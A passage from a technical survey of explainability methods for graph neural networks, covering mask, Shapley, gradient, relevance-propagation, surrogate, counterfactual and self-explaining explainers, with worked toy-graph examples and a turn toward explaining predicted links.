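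Ying and colleagues propose combining the explanations for individual nodes into one explanation for their whole class. They pick a reference node near the class's average embedding, align the other explanations to that node's, and take the median of the aligned adjacency matrices. Alignment is hard because it is closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, a problem with no known efficient general algorithm.

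### Training one network to produce the masks

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, avoid repeating the optimization. Their method, PGExplainer, trains one small network that computes a mask value for any edge from node embeddings. To explain the classification of node $v$, the network takes the embeddings of the edge's two endpoints and of $v$ itself:

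$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\bigl([z_i;\,z_j;\,z_v]\bigr)$$

During training, the method draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and sets the edge's strength to

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is close to zero, the edge is almost fully present with probability $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$ and almost fully absent otherwise. A higher temperature gives a smoother function with useful gradients. The objective is GNNExplainer's, averaged over many random subgraphs and predictions.

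Once trained, PGExplainer needs one pass over the edges per prediction, while GNNExplainer needs one for each optimization step. Luo and colleagues measured speedups of up to 108 times. They also report accuracy up to 13.0% higher than the best earlier method's on node classification and up to 24.7% higher on graph classification. They measure accuracy as the chance that a random motif edge gets a higher score than a random edge outside the motif.

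PGExplainer's speedup over GNNExplainer doesn't include training time. In *GNNShap*'s timings on Cora, PGExplainer trained for 22.5 seconds and then explained 100 papers in 0.4 seconds, so its total time drops below GNNExplainer's after about 24 predictions. On a larger network of computer-science authors, training took 1,832 seconds, and PGExplainer would have to explain about 2,000 predictions to match GNNExplainer's total time.

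PGExplainer also can't distinguish nodes that have the same embedding. In the toy graph, a and z both have the embedding (1, 1), so the network gets the same input for the edge a–z whether it is explaining a or z, and has to return the same value. If b's embedding is added so that the network can explain links, the input is still the same for a–b and z–b, even though deleting a–z leaves the score of a–b at 1 and lowers the score of z–b from 1 to 0.5. Real embeddings are rarely identical, but nodes with similar embeddings and different neighbourhoods are common.

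The two papers also disagree about whether a carbon ring belongs in the explanation of a mutagenic molecule. On a dataset of chemicals that may cause mutations, Ying and colleagues count it as a success that GNNExplainer picks out a carbon ring along with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues count the ring as an error, because carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. They are right that the ring doesn't separate the classes, but the model may respond to the NO₂ group only when a ring is present. In that case, a subgraph that preserves the prediction has to include the ring.

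### Searching for a whole subgraph

Both methods give each edge its own value and encourage compact subgraphs only through penalties. In 2021, *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* introduced SubgraphX, which searches for subgraphs more directly. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of successive choices and spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well so far. Each choice prunes a node from the graph. SubgraphX scores each subgraph by estimating its Shapley value, treating the subgraph as a single part.

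Scoring a group is different from adding up the scores of its members. In the earlier example, there are two separate paths of two edges each, and either path is enough for the prediction. Each edge has a Shapley value of one quarter, so the edges of one path add up to one half. If we treat that path as a single part and leave the other two edges separate, its Shapley value is two thirds. Adding the path changes the output unless both other edges come before it, which happens in a third of the possible orders.

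SubgraphX is very slow because it runs the model many times for every subgraph it visits. *GNNShap* tested it on 15 Cora papers with fewer than 50 edges each, which took over 6,000 seconds, or more than 400 seconds per paper. *GNNShap* left SubgraphX out of its comparison for this reason.

### Estimating Shapley values by regression

A cheaper approach is to run the model on a sample of subsets and fit a linear function to the outputs. With $u(S)$ again as the output for a subset $S$ of the $n$ parts, the fit minimises

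$$\sum_{S} \pi_{|S|}\Bigl(u(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_{|S|} = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weights $\pi$ are highest for very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see. If the fit covers all subsets and must match the output exactly for the empty and full sets, the coefficients $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values. In the toy graph, the six subsets in between have equal weight, and under deletion the fit gives the same Shapley values we found earlier by averaging over orders.

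Duval and Malliaros use this regression in GraphSVX, where the parts are the other nodes and the features of the node being explained. They sample subsets of nodes and features separately to reduce the number of possible subsets from $2^{B+D}$ to $2^B+2^D$ for $B$ features and $D$ nodes, and they draw the smallest and largest subsets first. A distant neighbour's messages can't reach the explained node if the nodes in between are missing, so GraphSVX restores a shortest path to that neighbour and gives the nodes along the path average features.

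Duval and Malliaros also tested whether explainers ignore irrelevant information. They added 20% more features, all noise, to Cora and to PubMed, another citation network, and retrained the models. In explanations of 50 test papers, GraphSVX selected almost none of the noisy features. This test doesn't require a known correct explanation, but it can only detect one kind of mistake.

GNNShap (2024) scores edges instead. It first removes edges whose messages cannot reach the target. In a two-layer model, for example, a message between two nodes that are both two steps from the target would need a third layer to reach it. On Cora, this removes an average of 78 edges per prediction. GNNShap also skips running the model on sampled subsets that contain no edge into the target, because the output must equal the output with no edges. This avoids about 20% of the runs.

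Its other change is to sample subsets of every size. *GNNShap* compared explainers on 100 Cora papers by the average change in the predicted probability after two kinds of removal:

| Method | Top ten edges removed (higher is better) | Least important 30% removed (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.030 | 96 |
| PGExplainer | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.4, plus 22.5 for training |
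| Gradients | 0.108 | 0.021 | 0.4 |
| GraphSVX | 0.178 | 0.074 | 908 |
| GraphSVX's sampling in GNNShap's code | 0.200 | 0.062 | 24 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.206 | 0.009 | 7 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because they differ mainly in how they sample. Very small and very large subsets are nearly enough to find the most important edges, but adding middle-sized subsets makes the unimportant edges much easier to identify.

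GNNExplainer's poor results are harder to interpret. GNNShap deletes edges from the graph, as the test does, while the PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer suppresses messages. Part of the gap may therefore come from the kind of mismatch that Di Mauro and colleagues studied. Still, simple gradients beat both learned masks on both measures.

The regression needs enough samples, and *GNNShap* offers no guarantee on the error of its estimates. In its tests on a network of physics authors, the largest computation graph had 10,530 edges, so the regression, with 10,000 samples, had more unknowns than equations.

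A linear function also can't represent interactions. In the toy graph, the fitted function predicts a score of $0.5+0.54=1.04$ when only a–x is present, but the true score is 1.5. Part of the difference comes from the interaction between a–x and a–y, which is −0.5 when a–z is absent because each edge reduces the other's weight in the mean. The exact 2025 method for Shapley interactions, described earlier, improves on this by scoring groups of nodes as well as single nodes. It doesn't score groups of edges, which a user would need to find out whether two recorded links work together.

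### Learning the removal scores

Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution*, found that mutual information tracks fidelity less closely as the number of neighbours grows. Their method, LARA, trains a network to predict removal scores directly. For a set of neighbours $S$, they compare the output with only $S$ present to the output with everything except $S$. The score of neighbour $j$ is the average of this difference over all sets that contain $j$:

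$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\ni j}\bigl(u(S) - u(D\setminus S)\bigr)$$

Each set without $j$ appears exactly once as a complement, so we can regroup the sum into the average of $u(S\cup\{j\})-u(S)$ over all sets $S$ without $j$. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. It is like the Shapley value but gives every subset the same weight. For the three edges of the toy graph, it is 0.50, −0.25 and 0.125 under deletion. These values add up to 0.375, but the edges together contribute 0.5, so Banzhaf values don't divide the whole effect among the parts as Shapley values do.

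LARA samples a few subsets at each training step, keeps a running average of each score, and trains the network to match it. The network gives every node two vectors, one for its role as a source of influence and one for its role as a target. The attribution is the dot product of the source's vector with the target's. (This is the same design as many link predictors, so the coordinates of the explainer's own vectors are no easier to interpret.)

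After training, LARA explained about 238 predictions per second on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of over 160,000 papers, compared with 28 for PGExplainer and fewer than one for GraphSVX. Explaining 100,000 papers took LARA about 7 minutes and GNNExplainer over 3 hours. On most datasets, LARA also scored better on fidelity, both against other explainers and against a version of the same network that Rong and colleagues trained on mutual information. Some of that advantage comes from LARA's training target, which is an average of the quantity that the fidelity test measures. Like PGExplainer, LARA only estimates the scores, so its explanation of any single prediction can be wrong without the user noticing.

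### Enough to keep a prediction, or enough to break it

A set of edges is a factual explanation if the model makes the same prediction from those edges alone, and a counterfactual explanation if removing them changes the prediction. GNNExplainer (Ying et al.) and PGExplainer (Luo et al.) both search for factual explanations, but both papers motivate their objective with the counterfactual idea that an edge is important if removing it strongly changes the prediction.

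Factual and counterfactual explanations can differ even in simple cases, such as a graph with two separate paths of two edges each. If either path is enough for a prediction, one path is a factual explanation, but removing it doesn't change the prediction, so a counterfactual has to cut both. If the model needs both paths, the factual explanation contains all four edges, while deleting any one of them is enough for a counterfactual.

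In both cases, the factual and counterfactual explanations have at least one edge in common. This is always true when adding edges can't undo a prediction, because any deletion that keeps a factual explanation intact then keeps the prediction too. GNNs don't generally have this property. Suppose the toy model predicts an edge when the probability is above 0.7. With only a–z, the score of a–b is still 1, so a–z is a factual explanation. Deleting a–z also leaves the score at 1. Deleting a–x keeps a–z but raises y's weight in the mean from a third to a half, which lowers the score to 0.75, a probability of 0.68, so the model no longer predicts the edge. The smallest counterfactual explanation, a–x, therefore has no edge in common with a–z, an equally small factual explanation.

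A pharmacologist who wants to know which recorded interactions support a prediction needs a factual explanation. If they worry that a recorded interaction may be wrong, they need a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the records whose removal could overturn the prediction.

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, tested how well factual explanations serve as counterfactuals by removing the subgraphs that GNNExplainer had chosen and checking whether the predicted class changed. With subgraphs as large as the motif, the class stayed the same for 55% of nodes on a dataset of trees with attached cycles, 35% on trees with attached grids and 82% on the house dataset. But the subgraphs may not have been good factual explanations. On the house dataset, GNNExplainer's accuracy was only 0.24, which suggests that many of the removed edges lay outside the houses and may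 not have mattered.

### Searching for the fewest deletions

CF-GNNExplainer, the method that Lucic and colleagues propose, looks for counterfactuals directly. It gives every edge an adjustable number, applies the sigmoid, and deletes the edge if the result is below 0.5. It then runs the model on the remaining graph with updated neighbour counts, so it uses structural deletion. The loss has two terms:

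$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{1}[\text{same class}]\cdot \mathrm{NLL} \;+\; \beta\cdot(\text{number of deleted edges})$$

NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the altered graph. While the prediction stays the same, the first term pushes this probability down. Once the prediction changes, the first term becomes zero and the second term favours restoring deleted edges. The method runs for up to 500 steps and returns the smallest set of deletions that changed the prediction. Users don't have to choose the size of the explanation in advance. Running time grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of nodes in the neighbourhood.

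When it succeeded, the method deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, depending on the dataset, with an accuracy of at least 94%. But it found no counterfactual for 21% of nodes on the cycle dataset, 7% on the grid dataset and 39% on the house dataset. These failures come from the search, because a baseline that deleted edges at random found a counterfactual for every node, although it deleted about 503 edges on average on the house dataset. So a failed search doesn't show that a prediction is robust.

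### Adding edges and changing features

Deleting edges can't change some predictions. In the toy graph, the model gives y–b a score of 0.5, or a probability of 0.62, and so predicts no edge at the same cut-off of 0.7. The only edge that affects this score is a–y, and deleting it lowers the score to 0. Adding an edge between b and x raises the score to 1, and the model then predicts the link. A user who asks why the model did not predict a link will often need to know which added edges would change the prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues for adding edges, using drug-interaction networks as its example.

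*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) explains why CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges even if it has an adjustable number $P_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes. CF-GNNExplainer multiplies each $P_{ij}$ by the adjacency matrix entry $A_{ij}$. For a missing edge $A_{ij}=0$, so the product and its gradient with respect to $P_{ij}$ are always 0. The paper's method, XPlore, starts $P$ as a slightly noisy copy of the adjacency matrix and doesn't multiply it by $A$. Gradient descent can then add or delete any edge by moving its entry across the threshold. XPlore also adjusts node features.

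De Sanctis and colleagues compared the methods on 18 graph-classification datasets by validity, the share of cases in which an explainer changes the prediction. XPlore was best or tied for best on 17, and averaged about 15 percentage points above the second-best method. On a dataset of trees and cycles, CF-GNNExplainer reached 50% and XPlore 100%. This gap would be expected if the classes are about equally common, because deleting an edge can break a cycle but cannot create one.

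An ablation of XPlore separates its two improvements. On a set of mutagenic molecules, CF-GNNExplainer changed 10% of predictions, a version of XPlore that could only add and delete edges changed 46%, and the full version, which can also change atoms, changed 68%. On a dataset of compounds screened for activity against HIV, the edge-only version changed 0.3% and the full version about 30%. For that model, an explainer restricted to edges would miss most of the prediction changes that can be found by changing atoms.

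XPlore has higher validity, but it generally makes larger changes to the graph, and the original aim was to find the smallest one. Like plain deletion, it can also produce chemically impossible molecules. De Sanctis and colleagues use several graph-embedding methods to measure how similar the altered graphs are to the originals, and find that XPlore's graphs stay more similar than those of other methods at comparable edit sizes. They say this reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't solve it.

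Other recent methods limit the search or guide it differently. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that C2Explainer (2025) can add edges only from a larger graph that the user specifies in advance. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains node classifications by choosing both additions and deletions with strategies from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model. Lucic and colleagues had already noted that counterfactuals and attacks differ mainly in intent. A change that fools the model still shows how the model behaves, but it may expose a weakness that had little to do with the original prediction.

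Adding edges also makes the search much larger. The drug network that Borile and colleagues tested has about 24 times as many pairs of drugs as recorded edges, so allowing every possible addition multiplies the numbers to adjust by about 24. And if the prediction is itself an edge, an explainer that may add any edge can change the prediction by adding the link the user asked about. In the toy graph, adding y–b raises that edge's own score from 0.5 to 2.

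## How do the other families of graph explainers work?

Perturbation explainers change the input and observe how the output changes. Other explainers use the model's gradients, its internal activations, a simpler model that approximates it, or graphs generated from scratch. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the taxonomy that many later papers follow. It divides methods for explaining single predictions into four families: gradient, perturbation, decomposition and surrogate. Its separate branch for explaining a whole model contained only one method, XGNN.

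Newer taxonomies keep most of the 2020 one. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) names the same four families and adds a fifth for search methods such as SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues count as a perturbation method. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) first separates explainers for trained models from models that produce their own explanations, which the 2020 taxonomy leaves out. The whole-model branch also now includes many methods besides XGNN.

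### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score with respect to an edge's weight is how fast the score changes as the weight changes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes it for every edge in one backward pass. But a gradient only describes how the score responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though removing $x$ by setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

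Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual input. For an unweighted graph, the baseline can be the same graph with all edge weights at zero, as in *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling of Multiplexed Tissue* (2022). If $F(\alpha)$ is the model's output when every edge has weight $\alpha$, the score of edge $e$ is

$$IG_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha)}{\partial w_e}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_e IG_e = F(1)-F(0)$$

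The second equation is the completeness property, which means that the scores add up to the combined effect of all the edges on the output. It holds because the output's rate of change along the path is the sum of the gradients for all the edges, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change.

In the earlier example, where either of two paths is enough for a prediction, the output could be $1-(1-g_1)(1-g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the path strengths. When both paths are fully present, each gradient is 0, just like the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients average the gradients as both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. At strength $\alpha$ each gradient is $1-\alpha$, so each path gets a credit of one half. The Shapley values are the same here, but the two methods don't always agree. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero,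 integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input half.

In the five-node toy graph, multiplying messages by $\alpha$ gives the same scores as suppressing them: 0.33 for a–x, 0 for a–y and 0.17 for a–z, which add up to 0.5, as completeness requires. With cosine similarity, the scores become 0.16, −0.16 and 0. These add up to zero because the cosine is 0.71 with and without the edges, even though two of the edges matter. Borile and colleagues report the same signs for integrated gradients, while GNNExplainer's mask cannot mark a–y as negative.

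Completeness can fail if the output jumps. Suppose we apply the edge weights before the toy model takes its mean, so they also count in the denominator. The dot product is then 1 for every $\alpha$ above zero and drops to 0.5 at zero. The gradient for a–x is $1/(6\alpha)$, and its integral is infinite. A graph convolutional network avoids this because it includes each node among its own neighbours, so the denominator never reaches zero.

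Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps according to Sundararajan and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, measures the resulting error as a completeness gap, the share of the real change in output that the scores do not account for. More steps reduce the gap but take longer. A small gap shows that the sum is accurate, but not that the scores credit the right edges, because any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

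Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a weakness specific to graphs. In a GNN with several layers, partly present edges in the upper layers weaken the gradients that reach the lower ones, so the method underestimates information that travels along many edges. For example, suppose a direct edge and a two-edge path are each enough for a prediction. If the output is $1-(1-g_1)(1-g_2g_3)$, the direct edge gets two thirds of the credit and the whole path gets one third. (The Shapley values of the three edges are the same, so replacing integrated gradients wouldn't help here.)

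Gradient methods and GNNExplainer both need a differentiable model that accepts fractional edge weights, although Yuan and colleagues list GNNExplainer among the methods that treat the model as a black box. GNNExplainer's mask follows the gradients closely. For a simplified GNN and an objective without penalties, He and colleagues prove that an edge's best mask value is 1 if raising its weight from 0 to 1 always raises the score of the predicted class, and 0 if doing so always lowers the score. The size penalty also pushes irrelevant edges towards 0, so GNNExplainer gives harmful and irrelevant edges similarly low values.

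### Passing the score back layer by layer

Decomposition methods split the output itself into contributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, divides the score among the neurons that fed into it, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. One common rule, which *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (2019) uses, is

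$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i\,w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k h_k\,w_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight into neuron $j$ of the next layer (or zero if that weight is negative), and $R$ is relevance. For each $j$ the fractions add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance.

To explain a–b in the toy graph, we can treat b's embedding as fixed weights. The whole score of 1 then goes to the first coordinate of a's embedding, and LRP divides it among the nodes that contributed to that coordinate. Each neighbour gets the same credit that integrated gradients gave its edge, but LRP also credits a's own features with 0.5, because it divides the full score instead of the change from a baseline. He and colleagues note that for a single linear layer, LRP, integrated gradients and removing one edge at a time agree. Their results differ only in deeper or non-linear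 models.

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) compared LRP with gradients on a made-up epidemic. Sick people infect the neighbours they meet in person, unless those neighbours are immune, and a GNN predicts who is sick one step later. For one newly infected person, the gradients pointed mainly to that person's own health, because being sicker at the start would have raised the prediction. LRP gave positive relevance to the sick neighbour and to their meeting in person, which is how most people would explain the infection. The researchers inspected individual cases, which illustrate the difference but don't show how often it occurs.

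The same experiments show how the model's design limits an explanation. When the GNN took the maximum over incoming messages and a person had two sick neighbours, every method found only one of them. When it took the sum instead, the methods found both, but the GNN made some wrong predictions. Total relevance isn't fully preserved in networks with bias terms, the constants added at each layer, because some of it is assigned to those constants. Edges without features receive no relevance, so Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest collecting it from the intermediate steps, where it passes from node to node.

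Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that LRP can give different explanations of two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network computes $x_1+x_2$ directly and another computes $(2x_1+x_2)-x_1$ in two layers. With both inputs at 1, the rule above gives each input a relevance of 1 in the first network. In the second, the rule ignores the negative weight, assigns the whole score of 2 to the first bracket and splits it two to one, so the inputs get 1.33 and 0.67. Gradients give the same answer for both networks. This difference is a fault if LRP is meant to explain how the inputs affect the output, but someone who wants to know how a particular network does its calculation may expect the two answers to differ.

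GNN-LRP extends the idea to walks, the routes that messages take through the graph. In a three-layer model, it scores each three-step walk into the target node, so it can distinguish two uses of the same edge. Scoring every walk takes a lot of computation, because if every node has 64 neighbours, over 262,000 such walks lead to each node. He et al. describe a simple exact algorithm for finding the most relevant walks.

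Yuan and colleagues compared several families by removing the top 30% of each explanation's features and recording the drop in predicted probability. On the synthetic house dataset, the drop was 0.34 for GNN-LRP, slightly more than the 0.32 for SubgraphX. On graphs made from film-review sentences, it was 0.14 for GNN-LRP, 0.32 for SubgraphX and 0.09 for a random choice. So a method's family is a poor guide to how well it will do on a new dataset.

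All decomposition methods need access to the model's weights and activations, which is more than any other family requires. Someone also has to work out a propagation rule for each type of layer.

### Fitting a simpler model nearby

Surrogate methods collect examples of the model's behaviour near one input, fit a simple model to them, and use that simple model as the explanation.

*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses only queries to the GNN. It repeatedly picks random nodes near the target, gives them average features, and records which nodes it changed and whether the prediction changed noticeably. It then uses statistical tests to discard nodes that appear unrelated to the target. Finally, it fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and arrows with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

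PGM-Explainer can detect redundancy that leave-one-out scores miss. Suppose either of two neighbours is enough for a prediction, and PGM-Explainer disturbs each of them independently half the time. The prediction changes in half of the samples where the first neighbour is disturbed and in none of the others, so the test detects a connection. The Bayesian network can then represent the rule that the prediction changes only when both neighbours are disturbed.

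In Vu and Thai's example, a GNN predicts a node's position in a house motif. The Bayesian network gives the predicted position a probability of 47.2% when nothing is known about the neighbours, and 65.8% given the state of one particular neighbour. These are frequencies under random disturbance, not the GNN's confidence in its original prediction. Vu and Thai prove that the selected nodes include everything statistically relevant to the target if some Bayesian network captures all the dependencies exactly and the tests give correct results. With a limited number of samples, the tests can be wrong.

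GraphLIME explains features instead, and it doesn't have to disturb anything. Its examples are the nodes within a few steps of the target, together with the GNN's predictions for them. Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\Bigl\|\bar L-\sum_{s}\alpha_s\bar K_s\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_s\alpha_s$$

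The matrix $\bar L$ records how similar the GNN's outputs are for each pair of nodes, and $\bar K_s$ records how similar the two nodes are in feature $s$. The method looks for a few features whose similarities together reproduce those of the outputs. The weights $\alpha_s$ are the explanation, and the penalty $\lambda$ pushes most of them to zero. This objective is convex, unlike GNNExplainer's, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

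Because GraphLIME takes its examples from near the target, it can miss features that the GNN relies on. If every nearby paper contains a certain word, that word doesn't vary among the examples, so GraphLIME can't select it. It also doesn't explain the role of edges. Toyokuni and Yamada extend it by deleting random nodes or edges and using the presence or absence of each one as a feature. They tested the extension on a GNN that distinguishes plain cycles from wheels, which have an extra hub node in the middle. Both the extension and SubgraphX found the hub more accurately than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

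### Describing a whole class

Every method so far explains one prediction. XGNN, which Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, designed for graph classifiers, looks for a graph that the model assigns to a chosen class $c$ with the highest possible probability:

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P\bigl(f(G)=c\bigr)$$

In XGNN, a generator builds the graph one edge at a time. For molecules, it might start with a single carbon atom and at each step either join two existing atoms or attach a new one. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a higher reward more likely. *PAGE* (2022) describes the reward for each step as having three terms: the class probability of the graph so far, an average score from several trial continuations of it, and a term for obeying domain rules, such as that an atom can't have more bonds than its valency allows. XGNN needs the classifier's outputs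 for the graphs it generates, but not its gradients.

The generated graph shows what is enough for the model to predict a class. It may look nothing like the real graphs in that class, and Yuan and colleagues warn in their survey that the generated patterns may not exist in the real world. Several patterns can also lead to the same class, and a single graph may not reveal this. According to *GCFX* (2026), DGX therefore generates a set of clearly different graphs.

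GLGExplainer, from *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), starts from real graphs. It takes local explanations of many predictions, clusters similar ones into concepts, and learns a logical formula of these concepts that reproduces the model's predictions. For mutagenic molecules, a formula such as "NO₂ group and carbon ring" could settle whether the model needs the ring, which GNNExplainer's and PGExplainer's inventors disagreed about. But if the local explainer always leaves out the ring, no concept will contain it and the formula can't include it. Some of the extracted formulas revealed incorrect rules that the model had learned.

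Global counterfactual methods look for a few changes that would move many graphs out of a class. GCFExplainer searches among edited graphs with a random walk that tends to return to graphs it has visited often. The usual measure of success is coverage, the share of graphs in the unwanted class for which the explanation provides a change that works. A chemist could use such a result to find one modification that makes the model classify many toxic molecules as harmless.

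### Building the explanation into the model

Self-explaining networks produce an explanation as part of each prediction. In one common design, a selector scores the edges and keeps a subgraph $G_S$, and a predictor then classifies the graph from $G_S$ alone. Training adjusts both parts together, typically with an objective like

$$-\log P(y\mid G_S)+\beta\,|G_S|$$

where the second term penalises large subgraphs. This resembles GNNExplainer's objective, except that the model's own weights change too. The predictor has met such subgraphs throughout training, so they aren't the unfamiliar inputs that cause trouble when an explainer cuts up a graph for a finished model.

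Edges outside the subgraph can't affect the predictor, but they can affect the selector, which takes the whole graph as input. In principle, the selector could keep a carbon–oxygen bond whenever it classifies a molecule as mutagenic and a carbon–carbon bond otherwise. The predictor would then be accurate, but the bond shown as the explanation would just encode the selector's classification. A self-explaining design also can't be used to explain an existing model.

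*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026) combines this approach with global counterfactuals. Its model, GCSGNN, learns a few edits to the embedding of a whole graph. Each edit sets some coordinates to new values. For example, setting coordinates 2 and 4 to 0.1 and 0.9 turns the embedding (0.2, 1.4, −0.3, 0.8) into (0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.9). A decoder converts the edited embedding back into a graph, and the edit counts as successful only if the model puts that graph in the other class.

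On MUTAG, a set of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, GCSGNN reached 99.8% coverage, compared with 34.5% for GCFExplainer. On a dataset of compounds screened against HIV, GCSGNN reached 80.3% and GCFExplainer 2.8%. GCSGNN's edits were larger, with an average squared difference from the original graph of 14.2 on MUTAG, against 8.8 for GCFExplainer. A version of GNNExplainer adapted to produce counterfactuals covered 87.6% of MUTAG with even larger edits. Coverage fell most when Zheng and colleagues trained the counterfactual part after the rest of the model, which supports their case for training all the parts together.

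### Classes of graphs and latent dimensions

GCSGNN comes closer than the other model-level methods to explaining latent dimensions, because each of its edits changes specified coordinates. But an edit describes how a group of coordinates can move graphs from one class to another. On one molecular dataset, Zheng and colleagues tried edits of one to four coordinates, and coverage was highest with four. The resulting graph also depends on the decoder, so it doesn't directly show what the coordinates contain.

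Most model-level methods don't refer to embedding coordinates. XGNN produces graphs for a class, GLGExplainer produces a formula for a class, and *GnnXemplar* (2025) uses written rules to give one explanation per class of nodes. A link predictor has only two classes, "edge" and "no edge". A perfect explanation of "edge" might be that the two nodes share many neighbours, but this wouldn't show which coordinates carry which part of that information.

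One could reward XGNN's generator for raising a single coordinate of a node's embedding instead of a class probability. The resulting graphs would show what activates that dimension in a GNN. This wouldn't work for DeepWalk, which has no network to run on a new graph. It would also only partly explain a dot-product score, because a coordinate's contribution to an edge depends on its value at both nodes. Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla instead train each coordinate of their self-explainable embeddings to correspond to a part of the graph.

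| Family | What is explained | Access needed | Local or global | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One prediction | Outputs; also gradients for learned masks | Local | Scores, a subgraph or a set of changes |
| Gradient | One prediction | Gradients and fractional inputs | Local | Signed scores for edges or features |
| Decomposition | One prediction | Weights and activations | Local | Relevance of features, nodes or walks |
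| Surrogate | One prediction | Outputs | Local | A simple model or a few features |
| Graph generation (XGNN) | A class | Outputs for new graphs | Global | Generated graphs |
| Logical rules (GLGExplainer) | A class | Local explanations and outputs | Global | A formula over concepts |
| Global counterfactuals (GCFExplainer) | A class | Outputs for edited graphs | Global | A few counterfactual graphs |
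| Self-explaining networks | One prediction; in GCSGNN also a class | Control over training | Mostly local | A subgraph, or edits to an embedding |

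## What changes when the prediction to be explained is an edge?

Researchers designed most of these explainers to explain the predicted class of a node or of a whole graph. A predicted edge depends on two nodes, so an explainer has to search two neighbourhoods, and whether an edge near one endpoint supports or weakens the prediction depends on the embedding of the other endpoint.

### Two neighbourhoods and a decoder

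The computation graph of a candidate edge combines those of its two endpoints. *PaGE-Link* points out that if each endpoint's graph has about $m$ edges and the two barely overlap, the combined graph has nearly $2m$. The number of possible subgraphs is then roughly squared. For two Cora papers whose computation graphs each have the average 159 edges, that number could rise from about $7\times10^{47}$ to $5\times10^{95}$.

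The decoder determines what each edge's effect is worth. Suppose removing an edge changes the endpoint embeddings from $z_u$ and $z_v$ to $z_u-\delta_u$ and $z_v-\delta_v$. With a dot product, the edge's leave-one-out score is

$$s-s' = \delta_u\cdot z_v + z_u\cdot\delta_v - \delta_u\cdot\delta_v$$

The first term measures how far the edge moves $u$'s embedding in the direction of $v$'s, and the second does the same for $v$. The last term corrects for double counting when the edge affects both endpoints. (With cosine similarity, an edge that only lengthens an embedding has no effect.)

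In the five-node toy graph, deleting a–x changes a's embedding from (1, 1) to (0.75, 1.25), so $\delta_a=(0.25,-0.25)$. That one change gives a–x a score of 0.25 for the link a–b, 0 for a–z and −0.25 for a–y. So a–x counts towards predicting a–b, against predicting a–y, and neither way for a–z.

An edge can also affect a link's predicted score without touching either of the link's endpoints. Suppose we add a second layer of the same kind to the toy model and score the candidate link x–y. Node z's message reaches both x and y through a, and suppressing the edge a–z lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.22. The drop of 1.28 is the sum of 0.67 from the change in x and 0.67 from the change in y, minus 0.06 for double counting.

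Some explainers follow this structure directly. For networks that change over time, *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) uses a separate tree to trace each endpoint's embedding back to past events, then divides the final score between the two embeddings.

### Running a mask explainer on a link

GNNExplainer works on links without modification, because it only needs a function that takes a masked graph and returns a probability. We can wrap the encoder and decoder into one such function:

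$$F_{uv}(m)=\sigma\bigl(z_u(A\odot m,X)\cdot z_v(A\odot m,X)\bigr)$$

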